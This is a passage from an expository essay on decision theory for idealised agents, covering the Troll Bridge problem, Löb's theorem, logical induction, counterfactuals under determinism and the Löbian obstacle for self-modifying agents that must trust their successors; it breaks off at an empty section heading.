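4. So PA proves □B → B, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

Since the agent's probabilities are consistent with this proof too, it expects exactly −10 from crossing, so it stays. The argument's only assumption about the payoffs is that an explosion is worse than staying, so the same result follows for a loss of 0.000001.

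It relies on these assumptions:

- The agent gives probability 0 to every statement that PA refutes. This makes it logically omniscient, since it never overlooks a proof.
- PA can define P and prove that P has this property.
- The agent ranks actions as evidential decision theory does.
- The agent follows rule 1 when crossing has probability zero, and rule 2 when staying does.
- The agent stays if the two expected payoffs are equal.
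- PA can prove what the troll does and that staying pays 0.

Demski chose the rule for ties to keep the number of cases small. If the agent crossed on ties instead, Demski would also have the troll blow up the bridge on ties. Changing the troll seems unnecessary here, because the proof compares −10 with 0, which are not tied. The tie rule matters only if an explosion has a payoff of 0.

To conclude that the agent really stays, one also has to rule out rule 1. If PA is sound and the agent gives probability zero only to statements PA refutes, rule 1 never applies, for the same reason that the original chicken rule never applies when PA is sound.

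### Why 99 percent confidence does not help

The sum at the start used the agent's overall probability that PA is consistent. Evidential decision theory uses the probability given that the agent crosses, and the two can be very different. By the theorem, the agent crosses only under rule 1. If PA can also prove that the agent gives probability zero only to refutable statements, then PA proves that the agent crosses if and only if PA proves that it does not. This is the equation p ↔ □¬p, whose solution is □⊥. So PA proves that the agent crosses exactly when PA is inconsistent, and an agent that is 99 percent sure of PA's consistency has these probabilities:

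| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent crosses | 0% | 1% |
| The agent stays | 99% | 0% |

All the probability of crossing falls in cases where the bridge blows up. Raising the agent's confidence to 99.9 percent would make those cases less likely, but they would still contain all the probability of crossing.

Demski regards this as a worse failure than the proof-based agent's. An agent that can weigh risks has no independent reason to think crossing is a mistake, and he thinks it should be able to judge the odds decent and cross. But this troll looks at why the agent crosses, so the problem is no longer extensional and the objection that it is unfair is stronger. If the table is right, the original troll would treat this agent the same way, and it checks only whether PA is consistent, not the agent's reasons.

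### Can the agent avoid seeing the proof?

No real agent knows every theorem. Demski claims the argument works for any agent that respects the proofs it has found and eventually finds this one. A reader objected that □ then has no suitable meaning. If it means "PA proves", the agent may cross because it has not yet found the proof. If it means "the agent's search will find a proof", the search covers only finitely many statements, and Löb's theorem does not apply to such a system.

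Demski replied that, under extra assumptions, a length-limited prover can still prove a form of Löb's theorem about itself, and cited Critch's work. This only partly answers the objection, because Critch's theorem guarantees nothing for a single fixed limit. It suits an agent that meets many bridges and thinks longer at each, but not one that faces a single bridge.

Another reader proposed that the agent stop thinking when it sees that a line of thought is dangerous, or return to an earlier state and avoid that line. Demski pointed out that the Löbian proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, when its other beliefs are still unreliable. An agent that returned to an earlier state would repeat the same reasoning unless it had a warning not to, and the warning might reveal what it was supposed to forget. He gave the example of a predictor that punishes every action but one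 if the agent has ever realised this. An agent that realises it and then erases the thought is punished without knowing how to avoid it.

### From the chicken rule to random exploration

Crossing would be safe, and the agent might learn this by trying. Learning algorithms often force such trials by occasionally choosing an action at random, which is called exploration. Exploration solves the five-and-ten problem, because an agent that wrongly believes the $10 bill is worth less will sometimes take it anyway and find out that it is worth more.

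Demski argues that exploration is a relative of the chicken rule. He connects them through four rules:

- If you prove that you will not take an action, take it.
- If you give an action probability zero, take it.
- If you give an action a probability below some small number ε, take it.
- Take each action at random with probability ε.

The first two rules coincide if the agent gives probability zero to exactly the statements it can refute. The third extends the second to actions that are merely unlikely, since an agent has little experience of these and may judge them badly. The fourth replaces the agent's own probabilities with an outside source of randomness. The chicken rule keeps every action logically possible from the agent's point of view, so it can reason about each one, while exploration gives the agent some experience of each.

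A random trial also counts as a dumb reason to cross, so Demski has the troll blow up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if PA is inconsistent. Suppose PA proves that crossing in a given round has utility −10. An agent that respects this proof would cross only while exploring or under the chicken rule, and in both cases the bridge blows up. Löb's theorem then applies as before, so the agent refuses to cross in every ordinary round. The bridge blows up on each of its few exploratory crossings, so its experience never contradicts the proof.

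A reinforcement learner, which estimates the value of each action from past rewards, escapes this argument if it does no logical reasoning. It doesn't need a chicken rule, and a proof about its behavior doesn't affect its estimates. But the troll can still punish it for exploring. If the learner starts out expecting little from crossing, it crosses only when exploring, gets blown up each time, and never learns that a deliberate crossing is safe. If it starts out expecting enough, it crosses deliberately from the first round and keeps collecting +10. The Löbian argument, by contrast, applies to a logical agent whatever its initial expectations.

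Bell, Linsefors and colleagues prove that in Newcomb-like problems, value-based learners like these can converge only to a "ratifiable" policy, one that chooses only actions that are optimal given that policy. At the bridge, always crossing and always staying both seem ratifiable. If the learner normally crosses, crossing usually yields +10, and if it normally stays, the only crossings are exploratory and yield −10. The limit is more harmful in Newcomb's problem, where one-boxing is not ratifiable if the predictor responds to the learner's usual policy, because a learner that usually one-boxes gets $1,001,000 whenever it two-boxes as an experiment.

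The troll could also punish any agent that crosses without a record of safe crossings to justify it. No learner could build such a record, so all would fail. Demski does not count this as a real Troll Bridge. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he asks for a problem where the agent refuses to cross whatever its starting beliefs, and where it still seems that the agent could cross safely. The harsher troll meets only the first condition, since the learner is right to avoid an action that has hurt it every time.

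### Logical induction

The expected-utility agent above is unrealistic because no computable probability distribution can respect every proof in PA. A realistic agent is uncertain even about statements that logic settles. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) introduces this uncertainty with the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. The digit is fixed, but someone who cannot compute it might reasonably give each possibility a probability of 10 percent.

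*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) introduced the logical inductors that policy selection uses. The algorithm works like a market. Each sentence of arithmetic has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the algorithm's probability for the sentence. A theorem prover runs in the background and gradually settles more sentences. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time, meaning that their running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. The algorithm simulates them and sets prices at which their purchases and sales roughly cancel.

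A logical inductor is any sequence of prices that no such trader can exploit. A trader exploits the market if its potential profits grow without limit while it risks only a limited amount. If some efficient program can recognise a pattern in the truth values of sentences, the prices eventually reflect that pattern, often long before the prover reaches the individual sentences. If no efficient program can predict the digits of π, the price of each possible digit approaches 10 cents. The market also prices sentences about its own future prices. These guarantees hold in the long run, usually with no date by which the prices must be good.

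If PA is consistent, the prover eventually confirms the sentence "no contradiction has a PA proof of at most n symbols" for every n. If infinitely many shares in these sentences cost less than, say, 99 cents, a trader could buy them and profit forever. The same condition rules this out, so the prices must approach $1 as n grows.

PA's full consistency, ¬□⊥, is different because PA never settles it. If its price fell towards zero, a trader could spend a limited sum on ever more shares, for an unlimited potential profit that PA would never rule out. The same holds for its negation, so the price of consistency settles strictly between $0 and $1, at a value that depends on the particular inductor. A commenter on *Troll Bridge* concluded that an agent with such probabilities might well cross if it wanted enough to reach the other side and did not mind the explosion too much.

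### Does it cross for a while and then stop?

Demski expects otherwise for an agent that uses a logical inductor's expected payoffs given each action, explores occasionally, and meets a long sequence of bridges. He claims that it may cross safely for a long time, collecting +10 at each bridge and apparently learning that crossing is safe, and then find the Löbian proof and stop. After that it would cross only while exploring, so all its new experience would be bad.

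*Troll Bridge* does not include a proof of this claim; Demski writes that the case is more complicated than the others. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* gives an earlier sketch for an agent that chooses its policy at an early stage of each round. The agent gets 5 for staying, 10 for crossing safely, and 0 if the troll blows up the bridge, which happens only when the agent is exploring.

1. Suppose that by the early stage of round n, the inductor has a proof that crossing in that round pays 0.
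2. If n is large enough, the inductor's probabilities nearly agree with proofs of this kind. It expects about 0 from crossing and 5 from staying, and it selects a policy that stays.
3. If the agent nevertheless crosses, it must be exploring, so the bridge blows up and crossing pays 0.
4. For large n, a proof that crossing pays 0 therefore implies that crossing does pay 0. A form of Löb's theorem gives the conclusion without the supposition.

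Ending the early stage sooner only postpones the refusal if the early stage still gets longer each round. Demski wrote that he had not checked the sketch in detail.

Paul Christiano doubted the argument, warning that both "large enough" and the use of Löb's theorem needed great care. He suggested considering a trader that starts with 90 percent of the market's wealth and strongly prefers that the agent cross. Demski replied that if the price of a sentence jumps to $1 as soon as the prover proves it, such a trader would lose all its wealth once proofs against crossing appeared. In the ordinary version, prices only move quickly towards $1, and he acknowledged that this difference might block the argument.

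*Passing Troll Bridge* (2018) works through Christiano's suggestion. Its conclusions depend on the type of inductor:

| Version | What happens at the bridge |
|---|---|
| Prices jump to $1 when a proof appears | The agent probably stops crossing |
| The standard algorithm | The agent can apparently end up refusing |
| A version that limits the size of trades | The agent keeps crossing, if two assumptions hold |

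In the standard algorithm, a trader's budget limits how much it can lose. Once a sentence has a proof, buying its shares carries no risk, so the budget no longer limits how many a trader can buy. A small trader can wait for a proof that crossing is bad and then buy enough shares to overwhelm the rich trader that favors crossing. A proof that crossing is bad thus makes the agent stay, which is the step needed to apply Löb's theorem. The same loophole might bring back the five-and-ten problem, in which case the bill the agent takes would depend on the order in which proofs appear.

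The third version caps the number of shares that a trader can buy at once, even after a proof. A rich trader, called the enforcer, buys shares in "crossing succeeds" whenever their price is about to fall too low. The other traders can sell it these shares for about 51 cents, but most of the shares turn out to be worth $1, so those traders lose money on average. If the enforcer starts with enough money, it should be able to keep the agent crossing in all but the exploratory rounds. Even if a proof of disaster appeared, the agent would not have to believe it, so the first step of the Löbian argument fails.

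This construction assumes that the prover does not report explosions sooner than safe crossings. It also depends on an unproved claim that a gambler with favorable odds who starts out much richer than their opponent will very probably always stay richer. The capped market is not strictly a logical inductor, because some traders can exploit it with rapidly growing bets on sentences the prover has already settled, but the post claims that all the useful properties in the original paper still hold. Its author calls the result "horribly hacky" and expects that a proper solution will not need exploration.

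No complete proof of Demski's claim for ordinary logical inductors seems to have appeared since, and no result from 2025 or 2026 seems to settle it. A plausible mechanism could lead such an agent to stop crossing, but nobody has shown that every such agent must.

Demski returned to the idea of loosening the link between proof and belief in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*. He agrees that it can block the argument but finds it unprincipled. Anyone can make a sure profit by betting against an agent that is slow to accept proofs, so every ordinary standard for beliefs favors tightening the link, but tightening it once again makes the agent refuse to cross the bridge. He prefers to keep the link tight and change how the agent works out what an action would lead to.

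### Reflective oracles

Reflective oracles replace proofs as the basis for prediction. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about randomized programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Given a program and a number p, it answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with probability above p and "no" if the probability is below p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

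The oracle can avoid contradiction because it is allowed to answer at random. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability above one half, then does the opposite of what the answer predicts. Either definite answer would be wrong. If the oracle answers "yes" half the time, the program outputs 1 half the time, which is consistent with the oracle's rules. A fixed-point theorem shows that a single oracle can satisfy these rules for all programs at once.

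With such an oracle, two agents can model each other exactly. If each takes the best action given the other's probabilities, they play a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its own action alone. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that treats the forecast as another player's move takes both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and an accurate predictor leaves the opaque box empty. An agent with a different decision rule could consult the same oracle and one-box, because the oracle makes the predictions well defined but does not determine how an agent should use them.

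The oracle does not settle the Troll Bridge either. Its conditions restrict its answers only about programs that stop, and a program that searches PA for a contradiction never stops if PA is consistent. An agent that relies on the oracle alone therefore has no proof about itself to constrain it, and nothing determines its opinion on whether PA is consistent. Another difficulty, raised by the researcher Vanessa Kosoy in an interview on the podcast AXRP, is that the agents must agree in advance on which oracle they use, which she considers a strange assumption.

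### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel for agents whose environment is too complex for any of their hypotheses to describe. An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis is a probability distribution over everything the agent might observe. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a convex set of distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. Such a hypothesis can fix every even-numbered bit in a sequence at zero and leave the odd-numbered bits unspecified. For each policy, the agent finds the worst expected payoff within each hypothesis and averages these payoffs using its prior weights on the hypotheses. It then chooses the policy with the highest average.

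An agent that faces a predictor cannot in general predict the predictor, so it uses a hypothesis that leaves the forecast open. Kosoy adds that a false forecast leads to infinite utility. The agent's experience never contradicts this, because the predictor is never wrong. In Newcomb's problem the payoffs become

| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
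| Agent two-boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent prepares for the worst case, which is never a false forecast, so it one-boxes. Kosoy and Appel later expressed this less artificially. A hypothesis can rule out a false forecast by allowing no distribution after it, and the minimum over this empty set counts as infinite.

Kosoy claims that the framework handles a very large class of such problems, but it can fail when the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that never occurs. Suppose the closed box is transparent, and the predictor fills it only if it forecasts that the agent would one-box on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly forecasts two-boxing, it leaves the box empty. The agent then never sees a full box and cannot prove the forecast wrong, so it has to count an empty box among its possible worst cases. The framework works if the forecast is instead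 about what the agent would do on seeing an empty box. An agent that would one-box there can rule out ever seeing an empty box, because its choice would prove the forecast wrong.

None of this settles what an infra-Bayesian agent should do at the Troll Bridge. The framework does not require the agent to believe every proof it finds, and it is unclear how to pose the problem so that the Löbian argument applies. If PA's consistency is treated as ordinary uncertainty, the answer depends on how one writes the hypotheses. If "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge explodes" are separate hypotheses with weights of 99 and 1 percent, crossing is worth 9.8 and the agent crosses. If a single hypothesis leaves both possibilities open, its worst case is −10, and the agent stays put as a precaution, without any proof that crossing would be fatal. One suggestion is to pose the problem in an infra-Bayesian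 version of modal logic, but the outcome is unknown.

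## What "if I acted otherwise" means for a deterministic agent

Every conditional about an action that a deterministic agent does not take is a counterpossible, meaning its antecedent is impossible, and classical logic makes all such conditionals true. An agent that chooses by comparing outcomes therefore needs a rule that separates the right ones from the wrong ones.

People often make such judgments easily. Soares and Fallenstein give the example that internet encryption would fail if P = NP, that is, if computers could quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. This would still seem right if someone proved that P ≠ NP, although logic would then equally support the claim that encryption would be safe if P = NP.

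### Why decision theory needs counterpossibles

Soares and Fallenstein argue that the two standard decision theories avoid counterpossibles only in ways that lead to bad decisions. Evidential decision theory conditions on the action, but given an accurate enough description of a deterministic agent, the actions it won't take have probability zero, so probabilities conditional on them are undefined. Even when these conditional probabilities are defined, they can be misleading.

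One of Soares and Fallenstein's examples is an agent that trades stocks and sees a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. A researcher who can predict the agent perfectly finds out whether there is a scandal. The researcher then asks the agent for $100 million, but only if there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent will refuse. The researcher explains this rule in the request. Given the request, paying is evidence of a $100 million loss and refusing is evidence of a $150 million loss, so an evidential agent pays. But paying doesn't prevent a scandal. An agent that pays loses $100.2 million on average, including losses from scandals, and one that refuses loses $0.6 million.

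An agent that follows causal decision theory refuses to pay in this case but pays in a similar one, in which the researcher can release a computer virus that will cost both sides at least $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million within a day. The researcher releases the virus only if almost sure that the agent will pay, so an agent that would refuse never faces it. But once the virus is out, paying causes the smaller loss, so the causal agent pays, and the researcher can foresee this.

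The third example is a Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical program, with payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 3 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. If the copy cooperates with probability p, a causal agent expects 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it defects. This calculation holds the copy's move fixed while varying the agent's, although two runs of the same program can't return different outputs. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent should instead ask what would follow if its algorithm returned something else everywhere it runs, which is logically impossible if the algorithm is deterministic.

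The argument shows that familiar methods fail, but not that a better one exists. Soares and Fallenstein say they know of no formal method suitable for decision theory. They are not sure that it is meaningful to ask which laws of logic a program would break by returning a different output, or what else would change if it did. They are also not sure that any satisfactory general method is possible.

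### Two rules: provable implication and graph surgery

The proof-based agent accepts "if I did this, that would follow" when PA proves the implication. This rule works reasonably well when an agent applies it to itself, but it can fail badly for other programs. Suppose a program can return High, Med or Low, with payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, and its code just returns Low. Soares and Fallenstein use the usual search to find the program's best action, testing Med before High. PA proves that the program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. The search therefore selects Med as the best action, although High pays more.

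Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory instead uses a graph with a node for the output of the agent's decision function and arrows showing what depends on what. To evaluate an action, the agent sets this node to the action, cuts the arrows leading into it, and follows the arrows leading out. Judea Pearl developed this operation for causal graphs. Causal decision theory applies it to the physical act, whereas functional decision theory applies it to the function's output, so the output of every copy of the function changes too.

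A good test is an opponent that copies the agent's move 80 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise. A proof-based agent can't prove any definite payoff against it. With the payoffs above, an agent that uses surgery on the function's output calculates an expected payoff of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 for cooperating and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4 for defecting, so it cooperates.

Surgery also seems to give a sensible answer at the bridge. What the agent does depends on whether PA is consistent, so an arrow runs from PA's consistency to the agent's output. Once surgery cuts that arrow, crossing is no longer a sign of inconsistency, and an agent that is fairly confident in PA crosses. But this answer depends on someone having drawn the arrow in the right direction. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the method also needs a way to find the agent's algorithm in a description of the world,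 which might contain a copy written in another programming language, and an account of how changing one logical fact affects others.

The provability predictor shows why the second gap matters. The payoffs depend on whether the graph has an arrow from "the agent one-boxes" to "PA proves that the agent one-boxes". With the arrow, one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. Without it, two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever is in the box. If the agent's search is finite, PA can prove what the agent does by following its computation step by step, so the arrow looks right. The arrow is less clearly right for idealised agents, since the contrarian agent one-boxes but PA can't prove that it does. Yudkowsky and Soares leave open how to construct such graphs in general.

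### The proof-length conjecture

If proofs could show which conditionals are genuine, nobody would have to specify by hand what depends on what. One proposed way to do this is an informal conjecture nicknamed the "trolljecture". Roughly, if "φ implies ψ" has a much shorter proof than "φ implies not ψ", then ψ is what would have happened if φ had been true.

The motive was to filter out spurious proofs. A PA proof that φ is false can be extended in a few lines to a proof that φ implies any given statement. So if "φ implies not ψ" has only long proofs, then so does "φ is false", and a much shorter proof of "φ implies ψ" can't work by first proving φ false.

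The test works in Newcomb's problem when the predictor runs the agent in advance. PA proves "if the agent two-boxes, it gets $1,000" in a few lines from the world program. To prove that two-boxing yields some other amount, PA would first have to prove that the agent does not two-box. That proof would have to work through the agent's search, and PA can't prove it if the agent follows the chicken rule.

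Eisenstat's counterexample is the problem on which the agent confined to PA failed. Action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and $0 if not, and action 2 always pays $5. PA has a short proof that if the agent takes action 1, it gets $0. If PA also proved this conditional with $10 in place of $0, the agent would find the proof and take action 1, and PA could prove that it does. PA would then prove that the agent gets both amounts. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove the $10 conditional, and the conjecture fails however strictly "much shorter" is read. Yet PA is consistent, so action 1 would seem to pay $10.

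In the comments, Fallenstein offered a second counterexample, the problem designed to expose the chicken rule. In it, action 1 pays $10 unless PA proves that the agent does not take it. PA again proves that taking action 1 yields $0 and does not prove that it yields $10, although a program that just takes action 1 gets $10. The payoffs here aren't defined in terms of consistency, so the conjecture can fail even when the agent isn't rewarded for being consistent.

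The conjecture is meant to exclude proofs that work by showing that the agent doesn't take the action. Neither of these proofs does that, because both reason backwards from the action to the search that produced it.

The test's result also depends on the axioms. In PA+1, "action 1 pays $10" in Eisenstat's problem has a short proof from the axiom that PA is consistent, while proving that action 1 pays $0 still takes the longer argument. Someone who applies the test in PA+1 therefore gets the right answer about the agent that reasons in PA. But if the agent also reasons in PA+1, and the payoff depends on PA+1's consistency, the test fails again.

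### Betting on deterministic laws

Philosophers face a similar problem about human choices. If the laws of nature are deterministic, they and the past determine what someone does. Either the past or the laws would have to be different for her to act differently. On David Lewis's account of counterfactuals, the past would be the same until shortly before the act, when a small "miracle" would violate the actual laws. On Cian Dorr's account, the laws would hold and the initial conditions of the universe would be slightly different.

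The philosopher Arif Ahmed turned this into an objection to causal decision theory. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives a version with these payoffs:

| | No miracle ever happens | A miracle happens |
|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Suppose bet a pays $10 if the laws of nature are never violated and nothing if they are, while bet b pays $1 if they are never violated and $11 if they are. Someone who is certain that the laws are deterministic and never violated should take a. But causal decision theory chooses b if it uses Lewis's counterfactuals, on which taking the other bet would have required a miracle. If she takes a, she gets $10 but would have got $11 from b. If she takes b, she gets $1 but would have got nothing from a. Bet b therefore looks $1 better whichever bet she expects to take. Dorr's account avoids this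 problem, but it fails in the same way if the bets are about the initial conditions.

*Causal Decision Theory is false* gives a version of another of Ahmed's bets, which is about the proposition Q that yesterday's state of the world would cause the agent to take Bet 2.

| | Q is true | Q is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | +$10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | +$1 | −$10 |

Bet 1 is $9 better whether or not Q is true, so causal decision theory seems to recommend it. But an agent who believes in determinism knows that she will lose $1 if she takes Bet 1 and win $1 if she takes Bet 2.

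Schwarz agrees with Ahmed about the bet on the laws but not about the bet on the past. Among other things, he doubts whether a proposition like Q is outside the agent's control, because it implies something about what she will do now.

### Elga's impossibility proof

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* (Elga 2021) describes the past in a way that avoids this difficulty. Let D be a deterministic theory that you think is probably true. Let H be the proposition that the state of the world at the start of 1900 was such that, if D is true, you now raise your hand. H is only about the world in 1900. You are certain that you can't influence either D or H.

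You face two problems with the same probabilities but different payoffs. In the first, you raise your hand to endorse D or keep it down to deny D, and you care only about being right. In the second, you get a large prize if H is true and a small bonus for keeping your hand down. This is Newcomb's problem with H in place of the full box. It seems obvious that you should raise your hand in the first problem. A causal decision theorist also says you should keep it down in the second, because doing so earns you the bonus whether or not H is true, and you can't affect H.

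Elga proves that no theory gives both answers if it values each act by what you should expect on the supposition that you do it. Write P₁ for your probabilities on the supposition that you raise your hand, and P₂ for those on the supposition that you don't. The proof can take this form:

1. Raising your hand is better in the first problem, so P₁(D) > P₂(not D).
2. Keeping it down is better in the second problem, however large the prize and however small the bonus. So P₂(H) ≥ P₁(H), because otherwise a large enough prize would favor raising your hand.
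3. If you raise your hand and D is true, then H is true. So P₁(H) ≥ P₁(D).
4. If you keep it down and H is true, then D is false. So P₂(not D) ≥ P₂(H).
5. By steps 2 to 4, P₂(not D) ≥ P₂(H) ≥ P₁(H) ≥ P₁(D), which contradicts step 1.

The proof doesn't depend on how you work out P₁ and P₂, so it covers evidential decision theory and most forms of causal decision theory. A new account of counterfactuals won't help if the theory still uses one such rule for both problems.

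Evidential decision theory avoids the problem by one-boxing. Functional decision theory would probably one-box too, since whether the world of 1900 leads to a raised hand depends partly on what your decision function returns. Causal decision theorists have a harder choice. They can say that you influence the laws, give up two-boxing in this unusual case, deny that these are genuine decisions, or stop valuing acts by supposition. Elga, a causal decision theorist, finds each option defensible and would rather not have to choose.

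### Replies from Fusco and Gallow

*Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) treats the laws as a very reliable predictor. In problems with predictors, an agent's probabilities can change as she deliberates, because leaning towards an act makes her more confident that the predictor expected it. So she can start both problems with the same probabilities and finish with different ones.

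In Fusco's example, an agent in Hoboken can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor left $10 in Hoboken if it forecast that she would stay, or $15 in Secaucus if it forecast that she would go. If she is 75 percent confident of staying, she expects $7.50 from staying and $3.75 from going. As she leans towards staying, she grows more confident that the money is in Hoboken, and she stays. In a second problem, a predictor has put $20 in her bank account if it forecast that she would stay, and $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever it forecast. Going is now worth $5 more either way, so she goes. According to Fusco, Elga's proof shows that no single set of probabilities supports both choices, but it still allows an agent to make both after starting from the same probabilities.

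If she faces both problems at once, the payoffs add up:

| | Forecast: stay | Forecast: go |
|---|---|---|
| She stays | $30 | $0 |
| She goes | $25 | $20 |

Neither act is better in both columns, so causal decision theory's commitment to two-boxing doesn't apply.

Letting probabilities change during deliberation doesn't rescue every form of causal decision theory, however. On Lewis's account, bet b in Gallow's example looks better whichever bet the agent expects to take, so deliberation never leads her to choose bet a. Elga also proves that if D is more likely than not, supposing an act can't leave the probabilities of both D and H unchanged. Assume that it does leave them unchanged. On the supposition that you raise your hand, D and not-H can't both be true, so P(D) + P(not H) ≤ 1. On the supposition that you don't, D and H can't both be true, so P(D) + P(H) ≤ 1. Adding these gives P(D)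 ≤ ½. This argument uses only one set of probabilities, so it applies at every stage of deliberation. A defender of Fusco's reply still has to explain why we should suppose a different past in one problem and different laws in the other.

Gallow accepts that if you had acted differently, no law would have been violated, and that the initial conditions would have been the same. But he denies that it follows that both would have been true together. As Schwarz explains in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*, Gallow evaluates a counterfactual with a causal model, whose variables must be able to take any combination of values. One model can contain the act and the laws, and another the act and the initial conditions. No model can contain all three, because the laws and the initial conditions together determine the act. The agent therefore takes the sensible bet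 on the laws and the sensible bet on the past.

Schwarz objects that the theory recommends each bet separately but gives no answer when a single bet combines the two. He also argues that the exclusion is easy to get around. Suppose the laws contain a number that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. If it were 0, the same initial conditions would lead to a history in which some well-known event never happened and you bet that it didn't. Let one variable represent only whether laws of this general form hold. This variable and the initial conditions no longer determine your act, so one model can contain all three. The theory then implies that if you had bet against the event, it would never have happened, which is a serious problem for a theory meant to keep the past out of the agent's control.

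Other replies change which facts stay fixed, or what counts as a possibility. McNamara's *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism* lets this depend on context. Elga also considers this approach, but notes that its defenders would have to specify how the context depends on the decision, which is hard when a problem combines both bets. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* suggests, as one option, adding impossible worlds to the usual account of counterfactuals. In such a world, the past and the laws could stay the same while the agent acted differently. This comes closest to the counterpossibles that Soares and Fallenstein want, but it leaves open the same question of what else is true in an impossible world.

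### How far the parallel with consistency goes

Crossing the bridge is a bet on PA's consistency, which the proof-based agent declines because PA proves that taking it would mean losing. Someone who follows Lewis's account can make the same mistake about the laws. If she expects to keep her hand down, she reasons that raising it would require a miracle, so D would be false and endorsing it would win her nothing. In both cases two facts determine the act, and the agent keeps one of them and gives up the other:

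| | Bet on the laws | Troll Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Facts that determine the act | the past and the laws | the agent's code and PA's consistency |
| Fact the agent keeps fixed | the past | its code |
| Fact it gives up | the laws | PA's consistency |

The person betting on the laws doesn't know the past in enough detail to tell which act it leads to. Raising her hand is no evidence against D, so the bet is a problem for causal decision theory but not for evidential decision theory. The agent at the bridge, however, knows its own code, and PA proves that it crosses only if PA is inconsistent. Evidential reasoning keeps it off the bridge, which counts against evidential decision theory.

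The remedies also differ. An agent that reasons in PA+1 crosses a bridge that depends on PA's consistency. More confidence in the laws does not help someone who follows Lewis's account, because in Gallow's example she is already certain of them.

The possible worlds Lewis and Dorr use also differ in kind from the worlds in the linear model. The laws and the past could have been different, so Lewis and Dorr can look for the possible world most like ours in which the agent acts differently. But if PA is consistent, it is consistent in every possible world. The low-numbered worlds in the linear model represent what PA can't rule out, not ways arithmetic could have been.

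A solution to one problem therefore may not solve the other. In *Decision, causality, and predetermination*, Boris Kment proposes that an agent should evaluate each option on the assumption that it is compatible with all the facts her decision does not affect. This gives a sensible answer to Ahmed's bet on the past. Bet 2 is compatible with the past and the laws only if they lead her to take it. In that case she wins $1, so she takes Bet 2. At the bridge, the agent's code is a fact its decision does not affect, and crossing is compatible with that code only if PA is inconsistent. Under the same rule, the agent would therefore expect an explosion if it crossed.

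## Whether the agent can trust its own reasoning and keep its own decision rule

An agent that can edit its own code can replace its program with a new one. To judge that option, it has to work out how well the new program will choose. Löb's theorem makes this hard even when the new program is an exact copy of the old one.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. A tiling agent is willing to build a successor like itself, which is willing to build another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor.

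### The Löbian obstacle

Suppose an agent takes a proposed action b if and only if PA proves S(b), the statement that b is safe. The agent considers handing control to a successor that applies the same test with the same axioms. To approve the handover, the agent has to prove that whatever the successor does will be safe.

1. The successor takes b exactly when PA proves S(b). So the agent needs a proof of □S(b) → S(b) for every b that anyone might propose.
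2. By Löb's theorem, PA proves □S(b) → S(b) only if it proves S(b).
3. So the agent can approve the successor only if it can already prove that every possible proposal is safe, in which case neither program needs a test.

Suppose b is dangerous and PA proves it. The agent still cannot rule out that its successor would accept b. To do so, it would have to prove in PA that PA does not prove S(b), and this is impossible if PA is consistent.

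An agent needs to trust its successor in general, without checking each of its choices. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) adopts the Vingean Principle from the 2013 draft, which requires a theory of trust to allow for an agent that cannot predict what its successor will do. An agent that could predict every choice would gain little from building the successor. The requirement matters for designs like Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, which *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes as rewriting any part of its own code once an internal proof search justifies the change.

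### How trust runs down

Stronger axioms help for a limited number of steps. Suppose S(b) is a Π₁ statement of the form "at no step does anything go wrong". If S(b) were false, something would go wrong at some step, and PA could prove this and so refute S(b). PA would therefore be inconsistent if it also proved S(b). PA+1 has an axiom stating that PA is consistent, so it proves □S(b) → S(b), and an agent that reasons in PA+1 can approve a successor that reasons in PA.

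PA+n proves that PA+(n−1) is consistent, so an agent that reasons in PA+n can trust safety proofs in PA+(n−1) but not those in PA+n. Each successor must therefore use a weaker system than the agent that built it. An agent that starts with PA+100 can build a successor that uses PA+99, which can build one that uses PA+98, and so on. After 100 steps, the latest agent reasons in PA and cannot approve even a copy of itself.

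Consistency is enough only for goals of the form "nothing ever goes wrong". It is not enough when the goal is that some search eventually succeeds. PA+1 does not prove □□⊥ → □⊥, because at world 1 PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. So PA+1 cannot rule out that PA falsely proves that a search for a contradiction will succeed. For such goals, each system needs axioms stating that the next system's theorems are true, so the systems again get weaker at each step of the sequence.

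### Partial ways round the obstacle

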